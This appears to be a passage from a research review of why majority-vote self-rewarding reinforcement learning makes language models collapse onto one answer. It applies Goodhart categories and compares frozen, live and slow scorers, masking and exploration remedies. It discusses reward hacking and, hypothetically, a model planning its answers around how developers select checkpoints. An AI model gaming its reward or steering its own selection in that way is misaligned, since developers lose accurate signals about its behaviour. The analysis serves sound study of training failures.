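Majority vote differs from other rewards because training changes the score of a response even when its text stays the same. For example, if the correct answer to a problem is 12, a response that boxed "1" in Ye and colleagues' run would probably have received no reward from the vote at the start of training and full reward at the end, though it was wrong both times. Filtering responses by the starting votes would have removed it.

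A defender of the extremal reading can reply that the developer is selecting a whole policy, not a single response. Each policy has a fixed average agreement, and training finds a policy with an extreme average. Near the starting policy, higher agreement goes with higher accuracy, but policies with full agreement can have any accuracy from zero to 100%. Manheim and Garrabrant's definitions allow this description because the states that a regulator selects can be of any kind.

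This description is consistent, but it doesn't match why developers trusted agreement. They trusted it because, within a single frozen model, answers with more votes were more often right. Nobody had compared many policies and found that the more consistent ones were more accurate. The description also doesn't distinguish rewards that change with the policy from rewards that don't, so it gives no particular reason to take the votes from a separate model. The causal reading does give a reason, so experiments with a separate scorer can test between the two.

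### Who the adversary would be

An adversarial Goodhart effect needs a second agent with its own goal. In majority-vote training, the developer is the regulator, so the policy is the only plausible second agent.

Manheim and Garrabrant's first kind of adversary knows how the regulator will select and arranges for its own aims to coincide with the regulator's metric. They name this case after Campbell's law, that people corrupt the measures used to judge them. If a model had the goal of preserving some habit and could predict that its developers would keep the checkpoint with the highest agreement, it could try to be most consistent in the responses that showed the habit. Nobody has shown that a collapsed model represents the vote, let alone plans around it.

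Gao and colleagues excluded adversarial effects from their results because they considered their models, with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, too weak to use adversarial strategies. They warned that their formulas might fail for models that could.

The other kind is the "cobra effect". According to a story that may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people began to breed cobras to collect it. Here the regulator changes the agent's goal by adding an incentive:

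$$G_{\text{after}} = G_{\text{before}} + M,$$

where $M$ is the regulator's metric. The agent then finds some variable that the regulator had overlooked, because it had been constant or unobserved, and changes it to raise the metric.

A trained policy might be an example of the cobra effect. The developer adds a reward for agreement but overlooks the model's tendency to box the same number whatever the problem. This tendency was too weak to matter at the start, but strengthening it raises the reward. The comparison holds only if training counts as changing the policy's goal. Cobra breeders knew about the payment and acted to get it, whereas training can produce the habit of boxing "1" in a policy that has no goal.

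Manheim and Garrabrant describe the ordinary cobra effect as a causal effect that an agent brings about by manipulating the metric. Without the agent, only the causal effect remains. They also allow for a non-causal cobra effect, in which the agent's own selection produces an extremal or regressional failure. Repetition under a confidence reward would be the closest parallel to this non-causal kind, but again only if the policy counts as an agent.

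Critics also complain that the adversarial category is too broad. It covers both a manager who falsifies sales figures and an employee who follows a badly designed bonus scheme exactly, though fraud and bad incentives need different remedies. The category also depends on who acts, while the others depend on statistics or causes, so a case can be both adversarial and causal. Manheim and Garrabrant accept that the categories often occur together.

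If every policy trained on a reward counts as an agent with an incentive, then every exploited reward is a cobra effect, including those in the racing boat and collapsed model examples. The label would then apply to collapse but be too broad to explain anything about it.

### Classifying by the source of the flaw

Some AI safety researchers match the four categories to where a reward goes wrong. In their scheme, flaws in a reward's design produce regressional or extremal effects. Flaws in its implementation produce causal effects when they let an agent tamper with the reward, for example by changing the program that computes it.

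Majority vote would count as extremal on this scheme, because the vote-counting program works as designed. The scheme also covers rewards that leave out something the designer cares about. Such a reward has many more best policies than the true goal, and most of them are bad. For example, an agent rewarded only for reaching a room may break a vase on the way, because the reward is the same either way. Majority vote leaves out correctness, and every perfectly consistent policy gets the maximum reward.

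The two classifications differ because they count interventions by different parties. Tampering is an intervention by the agent, but Manheim and Garrabrant's causal category also covers interventions by the regulator. In majority-vote training, the developer's updates raise agreement, so the effect can be causal even though the policy hasn't tampered with anything.

Mateusz replaces the four categories with three kinds of mistake about causes: being wrong about which variables affect which, about the form of those effects, or about the randomness in them. On this account, a Goodhart failure also requires a disappointed expectation. In the hundred-problem example, a developer who saw that 90% of the high-agreement answers were right before training, and expected the same afterwards, would be disappointed by the 60%, even though overall accuracy had improved.

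On this account, every Goodhart failure comes from ignorance or limited computation. Manheim and Garrabrant disagree when it comes to causal effects, which they say can occur without any misunderstanding. For example, a row of windmills slows the wind however well the builder understands the effect. Collapse is more like the windmill case, because agreement still becomes uninformative in researchers' runs even though they now know that majority-vote training tends to cause this.

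### Telling the effects apart

A developer with an answer key can track how the proxy relates to the goal during training. *Better Call Reward* (2026) did this for a legal reasoning model trained on a fixed reward for surface features of its text. In the second half of training, the proxy reward averaged 1.02 and the true reward averaged 0.03. The rolling correlation between them stayed near zero throughout and was often slightly negative, so the proxy was rising independently of the goal.

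For majority vote, it would help to calculate two correlations with the correctness of the trained model's majority answer on each problem. The first uses the trained model's agreement. The second uses the starting model's agreement on the same problems, which the developer would have to record before training. In the hundred-problem example, the starting model's agreement still correlates at 0.61 with correctness after training, while the trained model's agreement is the same on every problem and so has no correlation with correctness. This result would point to lock-in, where the old votes remain informative and training has only erased the differences in agreement between problems. If one answer had replaced all the others, the old votes would probably be of little use too.

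The table sets out what each category requires and how well the evidence for it holds up.

| Category | What it requires | Whether it holds here | What would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | An imperfect proxy and selection for high values | Yes, for votes and confidence alike, but it doesn't explain why pseudo-labels get worse | Wrong answers among a frozen model's most confident ones |
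| Extremal | Proxy values beyond the range where the relationship held | Probably for confidence rewards; for majority vote, only if the developer is selecting whole policies | Accuracy that falls as a developer selects harder from a frozen model |
| Causal | An intervention that breaks the link between proxy and goal | Yes, and the best fit for majority vote; also part of what happens with confidence rewards | High agreement that is reliable in a frozen model but not after training |
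| Adversarial | A second agent with a different goal | No evidence so far; the cobra effect fits only if the policy counts as an agent | Answers that change with the model's beliefs about how it is scored |

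## What happens when the scorer is separated from the model

Under majority vote, every update changes the policy that produces the next votes. If this feedback loop causes collapse, taking the votes from a different model should prevent collapse or change its form. If majority vote is just a poor proxy, like a reward model that overrates long answers, a policy should still be able to exploit it when the votes come from another model.

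Researchers can test the effect of this separation by changing only the scorer, the model whose answers supply the pseudo-labels. It can be the current policy (a live vote), a frozen copy of the starting model, or a copy that is slowly updated toward the policy.

### What each view predicts

| View | Live vote | Frozen scorer | Slow scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse is only sharpening | Pseudo-labels stay about as accurate as at the start | Same as the live vote | Same as the live vote |
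| Collapse comes from the loop | Pseudo-labels get worse as a common answer spreads | No same-answer collapse; the model learns the starting model's majority answers | Collapse comes later or not at all |
| Majority vote is an ordinary bad proxy | Reward rises and accuracy falls | Same as the live vote | Same as the live vote |

The sharpening view makes the riskiest prediction, which is that it shouldn't matter whether the votes come from the current policy or the starting model. This follows from the theorem of He and colleagues, in which the majority answer to each problem never changes.

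The prediction for an ordinary bad proxy is less clear than it looks in the table. A frozen vote works as an answer key with mistakes. To earn full reward, a policy has to reproduce the starting model's majority answers, including the wrong ones, and answering "1" to everything earns almost nothing. Freezing the vote therefore fixes the reward function in place, but it also means that nearly all the consistent policies that used to earn full reward no longer do. Someone who considers collapse to be reward hacking can say that freezing repaired the flaw the policy had been exploiting.

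### Live, frozen and slow

*Co-rewarding* compares all three scorers. In its main method, the policy writes eight responses to each problem, and a second model, the teacher, writes eight of its own. The teacher's most common answer becomes the pseudo-label for the policy's responses. After each step, the teacher's parameters move slightly toward the policy's:

$$\theta_{\text{teacher}} \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta_{\text{teacher}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{policy}}.$$

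The weight $\alpha$ rises from 0.99 to 0.9999 during training, so the teacher's parameters move 1% of the way toward the policy's at the first step and 0.01% at the last. In a 300-step run, the starting model's share of the average would fall to half by about step 75 and to about a fifth by the end. The teacher therefore follows the policy, but it is almost frozen by the late stage when other runs collapse.

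The frozen scorer uses the same method without updating the teacher. For Qwen3-4B-Base, trained on about 14,000 DAPO problems, the accuracy of the frozen scorer's pseudo-labels stayed at about 25%. The live vote's accuracy rose briefly and then fell to almost zero, while the slow teacher's rose steadily. Qwen3-8B-Base and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct showed the same pattern.

The frozen scorer's accuracy stayed flat, as expected, because a model that doesn't change keeps giving much the same answers. The live vote began with the same model and so with the same majority answers. If training had only sharpened those answers, the live vote's pseudo-labels would also have stayed about 25% correct. They fell to almost zero, so the model must have lost nearly all its correct majorities. This is strong evidence against the pure sharpening view, at least for these runs.

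The slow teacher's improvement doesn't fit that view either. Its pseudo-labels could become more accurate only if majority answers changed from wrong to right, presumably because training on some problems helped with others. With a moving scorer, the loop that lets a wrong answer spread therefore also lets the pseudo-labels improve as the model does, which can't happen with a frozen scorer.

Checking whether the policy exploited the frozen scorer requires looking at the policy's own accuracy. The table gives this accuracy in percent after training on the DAPO problems. AMC is a set of 83 competition problems.

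| Model and test | Before training | Live vote | Frozen scorer | Slow teacher | Reference answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base, MATH500 | 72.4 | 78.6 | 78.0 | 80.6 | 86.6 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, AMC | 20.9 | 50.0 | 51.7 | 54.4 | 61.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, MATH500 | 39.2 | 42.8 | 45.0 | 49.8 | 49.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, AMC | 10.5 | 17.6 | 17.9 | 19.7 | 25.9 |

The live vote's scores look reasonable here because they seem to come from before the collapse. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the paper's main scores are identical to those it elsewhere labels as pre-collapse, and MATH500 accuracy then fell from 73.4% to 2.8%. The policies trained against a frozen scorer ended well above their starting accuracy on both tests, which is evidence against the idea that any scorer with so many mistakes will severely damage a model. But these are single scores that don't show whether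 accuracy had already peaked, and the runs lasted only about three passes through the data.

The slow teacher might not stay stable in a much longer run. Its schedule stretches with the length of training, so in a run of 1,000 steps the starting parameters would have less than 1% of the weight by the end. If the loop view is right, a common answer would then have more chance to spread from the policy to the teacher and back.

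### Asking the same question in other words

Another variant of the method changes how the vote works, but the votes still come from the current policy. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, rewrites each problem with a new story and new wording but the same answer. The policy answers both versions, and the majority answer to each one becomes the pseudo-label for the other. A mistake that depends on the wording of a problem should then lose its reward.

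In *Co-rewarding*, training with this version was stable on the 7,500 MATH problems but collapsed on the DAPO problems, where the slow teacher did not collapse. The paper suggests that this happened because rewriting changed the DAPO problems less. Rewriting increased sentence complexity by 9% for MATH and 4% for DAPO, as rated by another model. The loop could also explain the collapse. Rewriting can expose mistakes that depend on a problem's wording, but it can't expose a habit that applies to every problem. If a policy answers "1" to everything, it gives the same answer to both versions of a problem, and each vote confirms the other.

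A longer run also supports this. Ye and colleagues trained a model with rewritten problems for ten passes through MATH, more than twice as many as in the stable runs. The model's outputs gradually became high-entropy and its training degenerated, though it didn't settle on one answer.

### Separate scorers that still fail

In one run, He and colleagues froze the majority answers to 1,024 problems, and accuracy on other problems still fell to zero. This appears to contradict the loop view, but they also froze the responses, so the model trained on the same old text throughout. In *Co-rewarding*'s frozen-scorer runs, the policy wrote new responses at every step, so the old responses are a likely cause of the different results.

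Fixed wrong labels alone don't seem to be enough to harm every model. In Rahman and colleagues' experiments, Qwen models kept their gains with 70% of the labels wrong, close to the error rate of the frozen scorer above. Llama models were less robust, so a frozen scorer that makes many mistakes may still harm some models.

A separate scorer doesn't follow the policy's mistakes, but it can still have exploitable mistakes of its own. Ye and colleagues tried process reward models, which are networks trained to grade the individual steps of a solution. Models trained on those grades also collapsed quickly, even though the grades came from a different network. One would expect this from an ordinary bad proxy, since a policy can find text that a learned grader overrates without changing the grader.

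He and colleagues contrast self-referential rewards with rewards that rest on outside verification. Some of these rewards rely on answers being easier to check than to find. If a problem asks for the factors of a large number, for example, a program can check the proposed factors by multiplying them. The program needs no reference solution, and agreement among the model's answers can't change the result. He and colleagues found early signs that rewards of this kind may avoid the limits they saw in self-referential ones.

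Outside verification differs from majority vote in two ways: it is independent of the policy, and it is correct. We can't tell from its success which of these properties matters. The frozen scorer is more informative because it is independent but usually wrong.

### Removing the wrong votes

Researchers can also keep the live vote and interrupt the loop at the update. In the masking experiment of *When Self-Belief Misleads*, the model still votes on every problem, but problems with a wrong pseudo-label get zero weight.

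Masking kept accuracy stable in Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters over two passes through the DAPO problems. Accuracy also stayed stable with Phi-4-mini, a small model from Microsoft, and with logic puzzles in place of mathematics. A live vote therefore causes collapse only if the wrong votes influence training.

But every view predicts this result, because masking the wrong votes corrects a bad proxy, stops the model from sharpening wrong answers, and prevents "1" from spreading to problems where it is wrong. Applying the mask also requires outside knowledge of the correct answers, so the reward is no longer fully self-referential.

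The paper's next experiment is more revealing. It corrects only some of the wrong pseudo-labels, up to a budget of 20% of the problems, and compares ways of choosing them. One way is to measure how much a wrong label changes the update. If $A$ is the list of advantages that a problem's responses would get from the true answer, and $\tilde A$ the list they get from the pseudo-label, the corrective advantage gap is the distance between them:

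$$s = \lVert A - \tilde A \rVert_2.$$

In the earlier example, five responses gave "12" and three gave "15". If the correct answer is 15, the pseudo-label reverses every advantage, and the gap is $2\sqrt{8} \approx 5.66$, the largest possible with eight responses. If the correct answer is 7, which none of the responses gave, scoring against the reference answer gives every response zero reward and so zero advantage, and the gap is only $\sqrt{8} \approx 2.83$. The measure is therefore higher for problems that the model sometimes solves but usually gets wrong, where the vote suppresses correct answers, than for problems it never solves.

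Correcting the labels with the largest gaps greatly reduced the collapse, but correcting wrong labels chosen at random or by the model's uncertainty did not prevent it. Which wrong labels remain therefore matters more than how many there are, and this is hard to explain by the error rate alone.

The gap can't be calculated without the true answer, so the paper's method trains small classifiers to predict it and to estimate which pseudo-labels are reliable. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the method obtains true answers for 20% of the problems and keeps only the 25% of pseudo-labels rated most reliable. Average accuracy on six sets of competition problems was 43.6%, compared with 44.6% using true answers for every problem and 36.5% using majority vote alone. Obtaining true answers for a random 20% of the problems and keeping all the other pseudo-labels gave 35.5%, no better than majority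 vote alone.

### Protecting the answer tokens

Ye and colleagues reward each response according to how many others share its answer, even when the most common answer is wrong, but their update skips the tokens inside the answer box. Even if every response answers "1", no update directly makes the token "1" more probable in the box. This blocks the most direct way for the votes to change the answers, though the reward still reinforces the reasoning that came before the box.

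The method remained stable for ten passes through the MATH problems, but training collapsed again without the mask. Ye and colleagues also tested applying only part of the direct update to the answer tokens. With a weight of 0.25 on those tokens, training stayed about as stable as with a weight of zero. With 0.5, accuracy gradually declined, and with 0.75 it collapsed rapidly. Because the damage increased with the weight, this is good evidence that direct updates to the answer tokens drive this kind of collapse.

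The benchmark scores show a much smaller effect. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the full method averaged 35.2% over nine tests, compared with 34.2% without the mask. Ye and colleagues report the best checkpoint for baselines that collapse late, so these scores can leave out most of what goes wrong after that checkpoint.

They also prove that masking makes the gradient for the answer tokens exactly zero. The proof covers only this direct effect. The same parameters produce both the working and the answer, so an update to the working can still make "1" more likely in the box. This didn't cause collapse in their runs, but that is an experimental result and might not hold for every model or for longer training.

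Their result complicates the loop view because the current policy still casts the votes, so separating the scorer isn't the only way to prevent collapse. It also supports part of the reward-hacking view, because training seems to collapse when agreement can be raised easily and to remain stable when it can't. The two explanations are compatible. Because the vote changes with the policy, a policy that always answers "1" can earn full reward, and training can easily reach that policy through updates to a few answer tokens.

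Collecting more votes had little effect by comparison, since extra responses can't correct the result when the model's most common answer is wrong. With the mask in place, raising the number of responses per problem from 8 to 64 left the average score at 34.4% and made each training step take five times as long.

Taking votes from several models might help with that. Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating System Bias in Self-Rewarding RL*, propose RLER, which combines rewards from an ensemble of models. An ensemble can outvote a mistake peculiar to one model, so one policy's habit of answering "1" would no longer decide the label. It offers little protection against mistakes all the models share, and models with similar training data probably share many. An ensemble also tends to label more accurately than a single model, so a stable run wouldn't show whether independence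 or accuracy had made the difference.

### How much exploration prevents collapse

Exploration, meaning any term that keeps the policy spread over several answers, also leaves the live vote in place. Hwang and Hwang calculate how strong it has to be for one problem with $n$ possible answers. They use the agreement reward and add a pull of strength $c$ toward giving every answer equal probability. If $z_i$ is the logit of answer $i$ and $p_i$ its probability, the average update is

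$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = p_i\Big(p_i - \sum_j p_j^2\Big) + c\Big(\frac{1}{n} - p_i\Big).$$

The agreement term raises the leading answer, and the exploration term lowers every answer with a probability above $1/n$. Suppose one answer has probability $M$ and the others share the rest equally. Setting the update to zero gives the strength at which the two terms balance:

$$c = \frac{n}{n-1}\,M(1-M).$$

The right-hand side equals $1/n$ when $M$ is $1/n$, reaches its maximum of $\frac{n}{4(n-1)}$ when $M$ is one half, and then falls as $M$ increases further. The starting value and the maximum separate three regimes. With ten possible answers, these boundaries are 0.1 and about 0.278.

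Below 0.1, the policy almost always commits to one answer, and above 0.278 it always spreads evenly over all ten. Between these values, the outcome depends on the policy's starting probabilities. The table shows the leading answer's final probability when the other nine start equal.

| Strength of the pull | Leading answer starts at 20% | Leading answer starts at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 95% |
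| 0.2 | 10% | 76% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 10% |

Exploration is therefore easiest early in training, before one answer has a large lead. Once the leading answer has half the probability, only a pull above the upper boundary can displace it.

The table also shows why preventing collapse doesn't necessarily make a model more accurate. If the leading answer is correct and starts at 30%, a pull of 0.3 prevents collapse but lowers accuracy to 10%, which is no better than guessing. If the leading answer is wrong, the correct answer can at best become equally likely, because Hwang and Hwang proved that exploration which treats all answers alike keeps them in the same order.

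They also tested exploration on a language model by adding a bonus for rare answers while training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with majority vote on MATH-500. They calculate that in a group of $G$ responses, the bonus has to be stronger than $1/\log(G-1)$ if the algorithm adds it before dividing by the group's standard deviation. This is easiest to see near collapse, when all but one response agree. If the bonus is $c$ times the negative logarithm of an answer's share of the group, the dissenting response gets $c\log(G-1)$ more than the others from the bonus but 1 less from the vote. Its total reward is higher only if $c$ exceeds $1/\log(G-1)$, which is about 0.37 for 16 responses. If the algorithm adds the bonus after the division, the bonus has to be two to three times as strong.

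With the bonus added before the division, the model didn't collapse. Its pass@32, the share of problems for which at least one of 32 responses is correct, was higher than without the bonus, but its pass@1, the accuracy of a single response, was lower.

Exploration can lower pass@1 while raising pass@32. Suppose the majority answer is right on one problem and wrong on another. Without exploration, the model ends up always right on the first and always wrong on the second, so pass@1 and pass@32 are both 50%. If exploration keeps the probability of a correct answer at 80% on the first and 10% on the second, pass@1 falls to 45%, but pass@32 rises to about 98%. The extra correct answers are useful only if something outside the model can identify them.

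Exploring separately on each problem may also fail to stop a push that all the problems share. Ding's bonus for a balanced mix of answers across problems directly opposed such a push, but the networks still lost their accuracy.

### When a remedy fits more than one cause

Together, these experiments favour the feedback loop between model and scorer as the explanation for same-answer collapse under majority vote. Frozen and live votes start with the same pseudo-labels, but only the live vote's labels become almost entirely wrong. This would also be expected if the breakdown is a causal Goodhart effect, in which training changes why the answers agree.

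The comparison changes both the age of the scorer and whether responses vote for themselves. Under ordinary majority vote, the eight responses that receive the rewards are also the eight that vote. With a frozen or slow teacher, the votes come from eight other responses. A fairer control would have the current policy write a separate set of eight responses for the vote. If that run also collapsed, self-voting couldn't be the explanation, and the case that the loop causes the collapse would be stronger.

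Researchers could also freeze the votes halfway through a failing run, when "1" has already won on, say, a third of the problems. If "1" then stopped spreading, its spread would depend on the votes continuing to change. If it kept taking over the remaining problems, where it no longer earned any reward, the shared parameters could spread the collapse without further changes to the votes.

None of these comparisons froze the scorer for a confidence reward, where the result might well be different. A frozen copy of the starting model would probably still assign high average log-probability to a phrase repeated hundreds of times, so a policy could exploit it much as it exploits the live version. The ordinary explanation, that the reward is a bad proxy, therefore remains plausible for confidence rewards, and separating the scorer may not help much.
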